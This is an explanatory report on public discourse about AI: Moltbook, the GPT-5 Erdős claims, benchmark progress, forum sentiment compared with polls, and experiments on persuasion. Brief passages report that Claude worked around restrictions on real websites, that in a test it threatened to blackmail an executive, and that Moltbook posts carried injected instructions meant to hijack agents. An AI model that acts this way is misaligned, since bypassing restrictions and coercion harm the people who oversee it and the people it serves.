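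Most people saw screenshots of Moltbook rather than the site itself, and the most alarming ones were soon discredited. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute investigated three viral images of agents discussing secret communication. He traced two to people marketing messaging apps for AI, and the third showed a post that didn't exist. Stewart's employer has warned for years that AI could cause human extinction, so he had no interest in playing down the danger. According to ArtReview, the screenshot that had impressed Karpathy was exposed as a fabrication within hours. Karpathy later called Moltbook a "dumpster fire".

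Moltbook's agent count was also misleading. Huamani (2026) reported in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* that the site listed more than 1.6 million agents, while the security firm Wiz found about 17,000 human owners. A Wiz researcher said he had told his own agent to register a million accounts.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate the agents' own activity from their owners'. OpenClaw agents wake on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at fairly regular intervals, while an owner's intervention makes the timing irregular. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li counted as autonomous, and 54.8% scored above 1, which Li counted as human-influenced. Li then looked for the first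 post on each of six viral themes, including consciousness, Crustafarianism and hostility to humans, and found that none came from a clearly autonomous account.

The method is clever but far from conclusive, and the traced screenshots are better evidence than the posting rhythms. An agent might post irregularly because its computer was off, and Li found no link between posting rhythm and other possible signs of human involvement, such as promotional language. Li's main evidence comes from a 44-hour shutdown that forced owners to reconnect their agents. Irregular accounts made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours after it. But elsewhere Li writes that the regular agents needed no reconnecting and came back before the owners did, which is inconsistent with the first description of the restart.

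Some corrections also went too far. Daily Dot reproduced an X post claiming that "everything on moltbook is fake". Humans could post as agents, and the post's author had directed a bot to announce a plan to overthrow humanity. But Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* pointed out that there were too many comments, arriving too fast, for people to have written them all. Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026) quoted a more careful but still strong claim from MIT Technology Review that "nothing happens without explicit human direction."

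*When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) gives a more accurate description, in which people write the files that set an agent's personality, beliefs and habits, and the agent then posts and replies to other agents without anyone approving each message. The agent that campaigned for encrypted messaging fits this description. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*, its owner had made its favorite app.

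The real danger, more mundane than a rebellion, was that agents with access to their owners' files were reading posts by strangers, some of which contained instructions meant to hijack them. 10a Labs classified 1.48% of 228,684 posts as openly malicious, such as scams and attempts to steal passwords. Forum users had noticed the risk early. In the Hacker News thread *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (swolpers, 2026), a commenter asked whether every post was a possible attack on the agents reading it. PC Gamer found a user of the OpenAI subreddit who dismissed the whole thing as "manufactured engagement bait".

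Later evidence has made worries about agents more reasonable. In October 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. This evidence comes from the company's investigation of its own systems. The Moltbook screenshots are not an early example of such behavior, because the events they appeared to show didn't happen.

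### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

In October 2025, OpenAI staff turned a modest, accurate claim into a false one in three steps. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks which are still open. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) reconstructed the sequence.

On October 12 Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI wrote on X that GPT-5 was "superhuman at literature search". He said it had "solved" one problem (the quotation marks are his) by finding that someone else had solved it 20 years earlier. Mark Sellke then wrote that the model had identified solutions to ten problems "listed as open", as they were on Bloom's list. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, restated this as "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". A reader who saw only Weil's post would have thought that GPT-5 had done original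 mathematics.

Bloom replied almost at once that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". His site lists a problem as "open" if he doesn't know of a paper that solves it, and GPT-5 had found papers he had missed. *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (Nusca, 2025) reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the episode "embarrassing", and that OpenAI staff who had spread the claim apologized. Weil deleted his post. The correction also changed slightly as it spread, with The Decoder describing Bloom's complaint as one of "misinterpretation", a milder charge.

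This correction worked about as well as a correction can. Thomas Bloom, who knew the most about the list, saw the claim and publicly explained exactly where it went wrong. He also gave the model credit, calling its ability to search the literature "already useful and impressive enough". Few claims about AI have someone so well placed to check them. If a company says that its model saves lawyers ten hours a week, nobody keeps a record that would settle whether it does.

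### "The next Gauss? Not so much"

Some journalists drew a broader lesson from the episode. Nusca wrote of GPT-5, "A better search engine? Definitely. The next Carl Friedrich Gauss? Not so much." This was a safe comment on GPT-5, since Gauss was one of the greatest mathematicians in history. eWeek made a claim about AI in general, reporting that the mathematician Terence Tao believes its "real power in math lies not in solving open problems" but in speeding up routine work such as searching the literature. The article paraphrases Tao, so the unqualified contrast may be eWeek's own.

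Thirteen months later, the broader lesson was wrong. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). This problem, open since the late 1970s, is an algebraic relative of the question of whether P equals NP. Roughly, the proofs show that no short sequence of additions and multiplications can compute a quantity called the permanent. AI also helped prove the Riemann hypothesis that month. On December 4, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem about the possible shapes of space, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026).

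Bloom's objection doesn't apply to these results. They settle questions that whole fields knew were unsolved, so the answers weren't already in a forgotten paper. The VP ≠ VNP proofs and the main four-dimensional result also come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every logical step, so readers don't have to rely on a company's announcement.

The new proofs don't change the fact that Weil was wrong about what GPT-5 had done, and Bloom's correction is still accurate. The mistake was to turn a finding about one model on one list into a rule about what AI is good for. Someone who reads the correction today could come away with a badly outdated view of what AI can do, even though every statement in it about GPT-5 is true.

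Mathematics may also be unusually well suited to AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where someone can verify the answer and its performance on open-ended ones. Proofs are the clearest example of a verifiable task. AI's success with them has refuted the claim that it only looks things up, but it doesn't refute doubts about whether AI can run a hospital.

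### The predicted plateau

Nobody can correct a forecast as quickly as Bloom corrected Weil. When Gary Marcus predicted that AI would "soon flame out", his critics could offer only a competing forecast. By the time the evidence came in, the threads where people had argued about it had long been inactive. Most forums don't move an old prediction back to the top when it fails.

Accounts of what Marcus predicted also differ. In Casey Newton's retelling, the limits of language models were permanent, while Marcus himself expected AI to keep improving. Evidence from late 2026 most clearly contradicts the strong version of the prediction, that AI progress as a whole was about to stop.

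| Test | Earlier score | Score in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract visual puzzles) | 3% (OpenAI's o3, May 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar interactive environments), standard setup | Under 1% (leading models, March 2026) | 79% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 8% (early 2025) | 74.2%, with tools (Claude Fable 5.2) |

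ARC-AGI-3 is the most telling of the three. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, so it didn't test obscure knowledge, but the leading models could solve almost none. GPT-6.2 Astra later scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Quoting the 100% without mentioning the adapted setup repeats Weil's mistake on a smaller scale, but even 70.3% is an enormous improvement in eight months.

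One benchmark could mislead, because companies can train their models for it, but a different kind of measurement supports the same conclusion. METR, which evaluates AI models, studied OpenAI's record of how well its base models predict unseen text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) calculated that the models' errors had been shrinking about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The original reason to expect a plateau was diminishing returns from bigger models, and these figures are evidence against that.

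The answer is less complete if "flame out" meant that the business would collapse. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap*, four times the figure Newton had cited for ChatGPT, so the product doesn't look like a passing fad. But part of the argument was about whether the companies would earn back what they have spent. A skeptic can still reasonably doubt that they will, because user numbers and test scores don't show it.

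Everyday mistakes will probably keep some people believing that AI progress has plateaued. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The best five got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right repeatedly and on slight variations of each question. Most errors involved recognizing what was in a picture. A forum user can therefore still post a real screenshot of a leading model failing at something a child could do, and get thousands of upvotes. Although the screenshot is good evidence that the model is unreliable at that task, it is very weak evidence that models have stopped improving.

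## Do technology forums reflect or reach the wider public?

A forum reflects the public if its members believe roughly what other people believe, and it reaches the public if claims made there spread to people who don't use it. A forum can do either without the other. A post can also be popular without doing either. For example, a screenshot of a chatbot's mistake can collect thousands of upvotes even if most people never see it and wouldn't agree with the voters if they did. Most researchers have studied what forum users think rather than how far their claims spread.

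### The mood of Hacker News

Zach Perkel, who directs applied AI at Fractal, collected 24,910 stories that reached the Hacker News top ten between January 2019 and mid-August 2025. He used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to analyze them and found that 52% of the discussion of AI was positive, according to FAUN.dev's *When Did AI Take Over Hacker News?* Gizmodo's *The Moment the AI Hype Cycle Really Kicked In* (2025) reported that the negative share of top AI stories rose from 27% in the first quarter of 2025 to 36% in the second and 42% in the third, the highest since ChatGPT's release. Perkel's data cover only half of the third quarter, so a few weeks of bad news could have pushed up the last figure.

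Dubach (2026), in *65% of Hacker News Posts Have Negative Sentiment, and They Outperform*, found much more negativity on the site across all subjects. Nearly 65% of 32,000 posts were negative, and these averaged 35.6 points, 27% more than the average of 28 for all posts. The gap between negative posts and the rest is wider, because the average of 28 includes the negative posts. The other 35% would have averaged about 14 points, so negative posts would have scored about two and a half times as much. But Dubach also found that a small fraction of posts gets most of the points, so a few very popular negative posts could account for much of the difference.

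Perkel's 52% positive share and Dubach's 65% negative share are compatible because Perkel's covers only AI, while Dubach's includes complaints about programming tools, software companies and everything else on the site. Perkel also looked only at top stories, but that probably doesn't explain his more positive result. If negative posts score higher, a sample of top stories should contain more of them.

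The classifiers probably matter more. Dubach relied mainly on DistilBERT, a small model whose standard version for this task was trained on film reviews and labels every text either positive or negative. Such a model may label a title like "Our billing system was a disaster until AI rewrote it" negative, although the title praises AI. Dubach acknowledges that the classifier may lean negative, but five other models also labeled more posts negative than positive. Dubach counts skepticism about announcements and criticism of technology as negative, and considers most of it substantive rather than abusive. Several Hacker News users had a similar objection to Perkel's labels. He had described one essay as negative, but they read it as merely questioning whether people want the future that AI companies are promoting.

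Another of Perkel's numbers looks too high. Gizmodo reported 337 AI stories in the top ten during the first 46 days of the third quarter. At ten stories a day, that would be about 73% of the places. In the 2026 count that Hacker News users discussed, only 50% to 60% of the line-up was about AI or written by it. GPT-5-mini may have counted stories that barely mentioned AI, in which case some of the "negative AI stories" were complaints about something else.

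Nobody appears to have repeated Perkel's analysis of mood for 2026. The newer figures measure how much of Hacker News is about AI. beekthos (2026), in *How much of Hacker News is AI?*, searched the titles of new submissions for the word "AI" and found it in 10.9% of them in 2025 and 14.4% in 2026. A search for a longer list of words, including model names, matched 16.1% in 2025 and 21.9% in 2026. The share seems higher still among the top stories that lcamtuf sampled, and beekthos suspects that votes are part of the reason. But people upvote stories about AI both to celebrate it and to complain about it, so these counts don't measure mood.

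### Why both sides think the site is against them

In February 2026 a Hacker News user asked, *Why is everyone here so AI-hyped?* A few months later another user, johnfn, complained that the site was hostile to AI. Daniel Gackle, the moderator who posts as dang, replied that opposite complaints like these were possibly the most consistent pattern the moderators had seen.

Dang's explanation is that people are more likely to notice posts they dislike, and that those posts make a stronger impression than ones they agree with. An AI enthusiast therefore remembers the attacks on AI and concludes that Hacker News is against it, while an opponent remembers the praise and concludes that the site is in favor. Three unpleasant posts, or sometimes just one, can be enough to lead someone to such a conclusion. Dang described a user who tried to show how vile Hacker News was by linking to an abusive reply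 that had come from Twitter.

Dang linked this pattern to the hostile media effect, the tendency of people on opposite sides to see the same source as biased against them. The psychologists Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper demonstrated it in 1985 by showing the same television news reports about a massacre in Lebanon to pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students. Each group thought the reports favored the other side.

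Dang thinks the effect is stronger on Hacker News than on other big sites because everyone there reads the same threads. Reddit users can stay in subreddits that suit them, and X users can choose whom to follow, so both run into fewer people they disagree with. If he is right, Hacker News could be more tolerant than those sites and still have a worse reputation.

Johnfn accepted that people notice what annoys them but argued that hostility over AI is different. When he was a zealot for the programming language TypeScript, its critics irritated him, but none attacked his ability as an engineer for liking it. Critics of AI, however, called the things he built with it embarrassing. He asked the moderators to remove such comments faster, along with posts by AI enthusiasts telling people they will become obsolete. Dang answered that more people have intense feelings about AI than about TypeScript,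 so the same effect would be stronger. He added that the moderators already try to remove personal attacks on any subject.

Selective attention can explain why johnfn sees so many hostile comments, but not why the ones about AI contain insults when the ones about TypeScript didn't. Stronger feelings could explain both. Checking johnfn's claim would require counting personal attacks in threads on different subjects, and dang offered no such count.

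Complaints from both sides don't prove that a forum is balanced. If four-fifths of comments were against AI, opponents would still notice the remaining fifth and might complain about hype. Perkel's figures suggest a divided site, with a lot of both praise and criticism, but he classified top stories, while johnfn was complaining about comments.

### What Reddit users say about AI

Findings from Reddit depend heavily on which subreddits researchers choose. The University of Rochester's *Who is more polarized about AI* covers 33,912 comments from 388 subreddits in roughly the first six months after ChatGPT's release. Comments in technology subreddits were more often strongly positive or strongly negative than those elsewhere. Commenters outside technology subreddits tended to say AI could improve society, although many worried about jobs.

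The university's article treats the second group as the general public. But that group included r/futurology, a forum about future technology, and r/wallstreetbets, where people discuss risky investments, and both probably attract people unusually enthusiastic about new technology. Jiebo Luo, who led the research, thinks technical users are more divided because they know more about the issues. Another possible explanation is that people with strong feelings about AI are more likely to join technology subreddits.

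*AI as a threat?* (2025) drew on posts from 2009 to 2024 in 72 forums for particular professions, from actuaries to firefighters. It reports that many people feared losing their jobs to AI while using it more and more in their work. A single score for mood would hide this combination, because a nurse who likes an AI tool but fears for her job might be scored as neutral. People in professions that rely on mathematics and problem-solving were less worried about being replaced.

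*Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* analyzed 122,506 conversations from April 2022 to February 2025 in 80 subreddits used by artists and other creative workers. Most were about how to use AI tools, and discussions of AI's capabilities and ethics surged only around major events, such as the release of a new model. A researcher who collected posts only during a launch could therefore overestimate how often artists think about what AI can do.

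The choice of subreddits also affected that result, since the 80 included some for users of AI tools such as Midjourney. Zhang and colleagues, who chose subreddits devoted to the conflict over AI, found a much angrier discussion of AI art.

The most direct evidence about whether Reddit users trust AI comes from Drexel University's *What Do People Really Think About Generative AI?* The study is based on over 230,000 posts collected from 39 subreddits about AI, dating from November 2022 to June 2025. It reports that 31% of posts expressed trust, 26% distrust, 1% both and 41% neither. The gap between trust and distrust changed somewhat around big announcements, but trust stayed slightly ahead.

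Trust here means a belief that AI is reliable, competent or acts with integrity. Most posters judged AI by whether it had worked for them, so their trust is closer to a belief about its capabilities than about its dangers. The article's title, which refers to "people", is also too broad, because those who post in AI subreddits are hardly typical of the wider public.

The researchers also sorted posts by what their writers revealed about themselves. Software developers, business leaders and academics expressed more trust than distrust, while people classed as the general public expressed more distrust. The overall figure may therefore overstate how much the wider population trusts AI.

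People may also learn less about AI's risks from Reddit than from the news, at least on medical subjects. *AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21,773 news articles, research press releases, YouTube videos, TikTok videos and Reddit posts about language models and health. Discussion was generally positive on all five channels and became more so between December 2022 and December 2024. Reddit posts and TikTok videos gave more attention to mental health and everyday wellbeing than professional outlets did, but less to risks. When people mentioned a risk, it was usually that the information might be wrong.

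### What representative polls find

Americans as a whole are much more negative about AI than most of these forum figures suggest. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five polls that chose participants at random and weighted their answers to match the adult population. In all five, more people were negative than positive. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a similarly lopsided result from a September 2026 AP-NORC Center poll on the speed of AI development.

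| Poll, 2026 | More negative answer | More positive answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, March | 55% expect more harm than good | 34% expect more good | 11% |
| Gallup, May | 39% say more harm than good | 9% say more good | 52% say equal amounts |
| Pew Research Center, June | 52% more concerned than excited | 9% more excited | 37% equally both |
| AP-NORC, September | 64% say AI is developing too fast | 8% say too slowly | About 25% say the pace is right |

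Quinnipiac's positive share is much larger than Gallup's, probably because many people choose a middle answer when they can. The exact level of support for AI is therefore hard to determine, but opponents outnumber supporters with either poll's wording.

One exception is the University of South Carolina's *AI Public Opinion Tracker at USC*, which found in December 2025 that a majority of American adults rated AI's effect on society as positive. Its question differed from those in the other polls, and its recruitment method may have differed too. Since so many other polls found a negative majority, this result is a reason for some caution about the size of that majority, but not a good reason to think that most Americans are enthusiastic about AI.

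Public opinion and forum mood also did not always change at the same time. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reports that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Perkel's figures for Hacker News show a sharp rise in negative stories during 2025, when this Pew Research Center measure hardly changed. Gallup's results were closer to the Hacker News trend. *Americans Cool Toward AI* (Gallup, 2026) reports that the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, with the biggest increase among adults under 30.

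Polls on what AI can do are less common. Gallup asked people to compare AI with humans on tasks such as driving, giving medical advice and recommending whom to hire. Americans rated AI worse than people on every task included in both the 2023 and 2026 polls, though the share calling it worse fell by seven points for driving and five points for medical advice. Most of those who changed their answer now consider AI about as good as a person, not better.

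Americans rated AI somewhat higher in July 2026, when the polling company YouGov asked how well it thinks. A third said it thinks better than the average person, and 29% said worse. The answers varied with the kind of thinking.

| Kind of question | AI is better than people | AI is worse |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 44% | 18% |
| Complex reasoning | 33% | 28% |
| Creativity | 25% | 37% |

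People who use AI a lot rated it higher on all three. They may have learned from experience that it is good, or they may use it because they already thought so. Some answers were partly jokes or political statements. Just over half of respondents said AI thinks better than Donald Trump, and almost as many said the same about Joe Biden. YouGov recruits from a panel that anyone can join, so its figures deserve less weight than Gallup's.

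The public's views on existential risk may surprise forum users most. In September 2026, 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac they were concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". Of the 1,202 respondents, 38% were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned and 25% not concerned (Anadolu Ajansı, *ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığın varlığını tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor*, 2026).

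Fear of extinction from AI is no longer unusual in the United States, and it has become more partisan. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported that concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. This counts against the LessWrong commenter's argument that people find the worry odd because few others share it.

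The 73% doesn't mean that most Americans expect extinction, because a person can be somewhat concerned about something that "could potentially" happen while thinking it very unlikely. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, an article for the online magazine The Argument, Jain (2026) reported on a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% called extinction from AI likely and only 6% named AI as one of their top two political issues. People also fear other harms more. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac University, said in the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that Americans are "much more worried about AI being used by people" to harm others.

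### Why posts are a poor sample of people

Forum posts differ from polls mainly because their writers are self-selected. A pollster picks people at random and asks them about AI even if it bores them, while a forum post comes from someone who joined the site, opened a thread about AI and cared enough to write something.

A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a forum has 1,000 readers, of whom 700 mildly like AI and 300 strongly dislike it. If 1% of the first group and 5% of the second comment on a thread, 7 commenters like AI and 15 dislike it, so 68% of commenters are negative. If those 15 write three comments each and the other 7 write one each, 87% of the comments are negative. A visitor would think nearly everyone there hated AI, although 70% of the readers mildly liked it.

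Prolific users also have a large effect on the results of Reddit studies. Drexel's percentages are shares of posts, so someone who wrote 50 posts counts 50 times as much as someone who wrote one. By the usual rule of thumb, about a tenth of users do the posting and voting, but nobody seems to have published the share of AI posts that comes from the most active accounts. Researchers with the archives could calculate it by counting posts per account. They could also give each account equal weight and see whether the results change.

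Collecting more posts reduces random error but not the error from self-selection. AP-NORC interviewed only 2,140 adults, but its poll is far better evidence of what Americans think than the more than 230,000 posts Drexel's researchers had.

Even polls become much less accurate when people can volunteer for them. Roser cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew Research Center put the same question to people it had recruited at random, 3% agreed. Opt-in pollsters can at least ask volunteers about their age, sex and education and adjust the results, but researchers who study pseudonymous Reddit posts usually can't.

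The evidence is mixed on whether technology forums differ from the public because their users work in technology. The University of South Carolina's survey found that people in knowledge-based industries expected better effects from AI than people in manual and service jobs did. But in a YouGov survey, 41% of Americans and 43% of people who had ever worked in the technology industry said they were concerned that a technology, not necessarily AI, would end the human race. If technology workers are about as afraid as everyone else, the alarm or scorn on a technology forum probably comes more from who chooses to post than from what its members do for a living.

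Forum posts are still useful for learning why people hold a belief. A poll can measure how many people distrust AI, but it can cover only the reasons pollsters thought to ask about. The Drexel researchers found that Reddit users mostly explained both trust and distrust by their own experience with the tools, and pollsters could use this to write better questions.

### How forum claims reach other people

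A quarter of American adults use Reddit, so it reaches many people directly. Hacker News has a much narrower audience, and its influence on the public depends more on what its readers do next. The blogger lcamtuf calls the site the most important collector of "geek news" and a major source of visitors to his blog. Bloggers who depend on those visitors have a reason to write about what Hacker News users like to discuss, and their posts may then reach people who have never heard of the site.

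Journalists carry some forum material to a wider audience. Gizmodo's article on Perkel turned a count of Hacker News stories into a report for general readers and concluded that there "appears to be an AI vibe shift". 404 Media reported on the bans in r/accelerate, and PC Gamer quoted skeptics in the OpenAI subreddit during the excitement over Moltbook. University press offices do this too. The Drexel and Rochester articles both presented Reddit posts as a guide to the public. Readers of these articles learned about an unusual group of people, sometimes under a headline about people in general.

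These examples show that journalists use forums as sources, but not how often they do so or whether they usually choose typical posts. Researchers could find out by sampling news stories about AI and checking which ones quote or link to a forum, and whether the forum discussion came first. The order matters because many popular threads begin with a link to a news story, in which case the forum got the claim from the press.

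Video creators may now reach more people than written articles do. EMARKETER's *Social platforms overtake news sites, redefining digital media reach* summarizes the Reuters Institute's 2026 Digital News Report, an international survey of news habits. For the first time, more people got news from social media and video networks (54%) than from news organizations' own sites and apps (51%). About 27% got news from independent creators or influencers each week, though only 3% relied on creators alone. A creator who needs a new video every few days can find material in a popular Reddit thread, which comes with a dramatic claim and a ready-made argument. But the survey doesn't show where creators get their material.

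Chatbots are a newer way for forum posts to reach the wider public. Reddit signed agreements in 2024 that gave Google and OpenAI access to its posts, and chatbots that search the web can cite Reddit threads. The Reuters Institute found that 10% of people use chatbots for news each week. In the United States, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 13% of adults use them for news and about four in ten use them to look for information. The information figure matters more here, because people who ask a chatbot "Will AI take my job?" may not think of that as looking for news.

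A chatbot could make a forum claim look more reliable than it is. Someone reading a Reddit thread can see its date, its score and the replies that dispute it, and knows that the writer is a stranger. A chatbot's summary may leave out most of this. It may also repeat an outdated claim about what AI can do if it relies on an old thread. How often this happens is unknown. To find out, researchers would have to ask the main chatbots many questions about AI and check which answers depend on forum posts, how old the posts are and whether they were right.

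## Does reading about AI online change what people believe?

Millions of people can see a claim about AI without changing their minds, because they already agree with it, don't believe it or soon forget it. Randomized experiments can test whether reading changes beliefs, and several teams have run them with articles, headlines and videos about AI. Nobody appears to have run one with a forum thread about AI, so the best available answer combines these experiments with similar ones on news and politics.

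### Warnings of catastrophe

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied 815 Americans with no background in computer science. Each person answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages about it. Four of the five reading packets gave a neutral explanation of either large language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests videos and products. The fifth, which the researchers called "Doomsday", contained excerpts from a report on catastrophic risks, a *New York Times* article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's account of a simulated test in which its model Claude threatened to blackmail an executive.

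The 97 people who read the warnings came away with a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of this evidence with Bayes factors, which are how many times more likely the results are if the reading had an effect than if it had none. The Bayes factor was about 147,000 for AI's effect on society and 37 for safety testing, and the researchers count anything above 10 as strong evidence. It was 0.68 for fear of losing control of AI, which is inconclusive.

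These Bayes factors compare the 97 people's answers only with their own earlier answers, so some of the change could have come from answering questions twice or from guessing what the researchers wanted to hear. Hou and colleagues also published the average answers for the other four packets, which allow a rough comparison.

| Belief, on a five-point scale | Change after the warnings | Change after the neutral packets |
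|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on society is positive | −0.40 | +0.05 to +0.13 |
| Testing can make AI safe | −0.32 | +0.13 to +0.27 |
| Humans may lose control of AI | −0.14 | −0.29 to −0.75 |

People who read the warnings scored about half a point lower than the others on the first two beliefs. The researchers had chosen half a point as a small but meaningful effect.

The warnings probably made people more afraid of losing control of AI, by between 0.15 and 0.61 points depending on the comparison group, even though the last row shows a decrease. Before reading, people rated statements that are easy to accept, such as that humans may rely too much on AI for important decisions. Afterward they rated more extreme ones, such as that humans may be unable to turn off advanced AI. Agreement fell in every group, but least among people who had read the warnings. The questions about safety testing also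 changed, so the result for AI's effect on society, which used the same question both times, is the most reliable of the three.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three larger experiments in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about existential risk, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results.

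Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, where the increase was 0.31 points, about half as large relative to the length of the scale. That increase was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run.

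Concern about present harms did not clearly fall. In the first experiment, the existential-risk headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms by 0.18 points out of five. The only sign that the headlines distracted people from present harms came from the second experiment, where people rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower out of ten. That drop narrowly missed statistical significance after correction, and the third experiment showed a slight rise instead. People in all groups considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

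These results count against the argument that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does today, an argument that Swoboda and colleagues also doubted. But Hoes and Gilardi tested what individuals worry about. A legislature with limited time for AI may have to choose between the two issues, even though a person can easily worry about both.

The word "capability" in these results is misleading. The question asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem, so someone could give a higher rating because AI seemed more powerful or because a disaster seemed more likely. After the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi recognized that the question might mix different things and added separate questions about likelihood and impact. The increase of 0.28 is better evidence about how dangerous people think AI is than about how capable they think it is.

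*Exposure to the Concept of AI-Only Social Media (AOSM) Concept Increases Perception* reports a smaller experiment, with reading material closer to what people saw on forums in early 2026. Researchers recruited 170 Americans shortly after Moltbook opened. Some read a brief article about social networks for AI agents, and others read about human-centered uses of AI. The first group saw AI as more of an existential threat, and heavy users of AI tools accounted for most of the difference.

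Part of this difference may have come from the comparison article, since reading about helpful uses of AI could have reassured people. The result for heavy users is also shaky, because each group had only about 85 people, and only some of them were heavy users. Still, it suggests that the idea of agents talking among themselves can frighten people even without the fabricated screenshots that spread on X.

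*If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* reports that stories of AI harm raised concern more when they had an identifiable victim.

### Newcomers and experts

The largest changes in opinion about extinction come from a live event. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for 13 minutes, discussed counterarguments with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey before and after the event.

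The audience was already worried before the event, putting the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment at 50.5% on average, assuming that companies proceed largely unimpeded. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. After the event, the audience's average rose to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 didn't change them.

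| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The pattern is plausible, because people have more to learn from an argument they haven't heard before. But the expert row depends on just two people who lowered their estimates. The survey also asked about familiarity only after the event, and people who had just changed their minds may have been more inclined to say they had known little beforehand.

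The averages are also rough, because people chose from seven ranges and Kestin and Soares calculated with the middle of each one. Someone who went from 59% to 61% would count as having moved 20 points.

The survey had no control group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him, even anonymously. The matched results leave out about half of the roughly 180 people who attended. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk about extinction, so they don't represent the public well, though they are a fair comparison for people who join a forum such as r/AIDangers.

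Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, randomly assigned people who work on AI to read one of four texts: an explanation of the risks by Stuart Russell, who coauthored a leading AI textbook; an older essay about dangerous technologies; a dramatic account of the near future; or, for comparison, a WIRED article that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but not enough to rule out chance.

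Only 87 people reached the final part of Field's survey, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Field thinks experts may hold settled worldviews that one text can't change. The Harvard results fit that explanation, at least for people who already know the arguments. If the explanation is right, a thread about extinction would have little effect on the regulars who argue in it and more on newcomers who find it through Reddit's recommendations.

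### Describing AI as a machine or a companion

Critics of AI hype often object to language that makes software sound human, such as saying that a model "thinks" or "decides", because they worry it makes people overestimate AI. This was the main question in Hou and colleagues' experiment. They tested it with the neutral packets, each of which had a human-like version and a plainer one. For example, a human-like version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plainer one said that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them.

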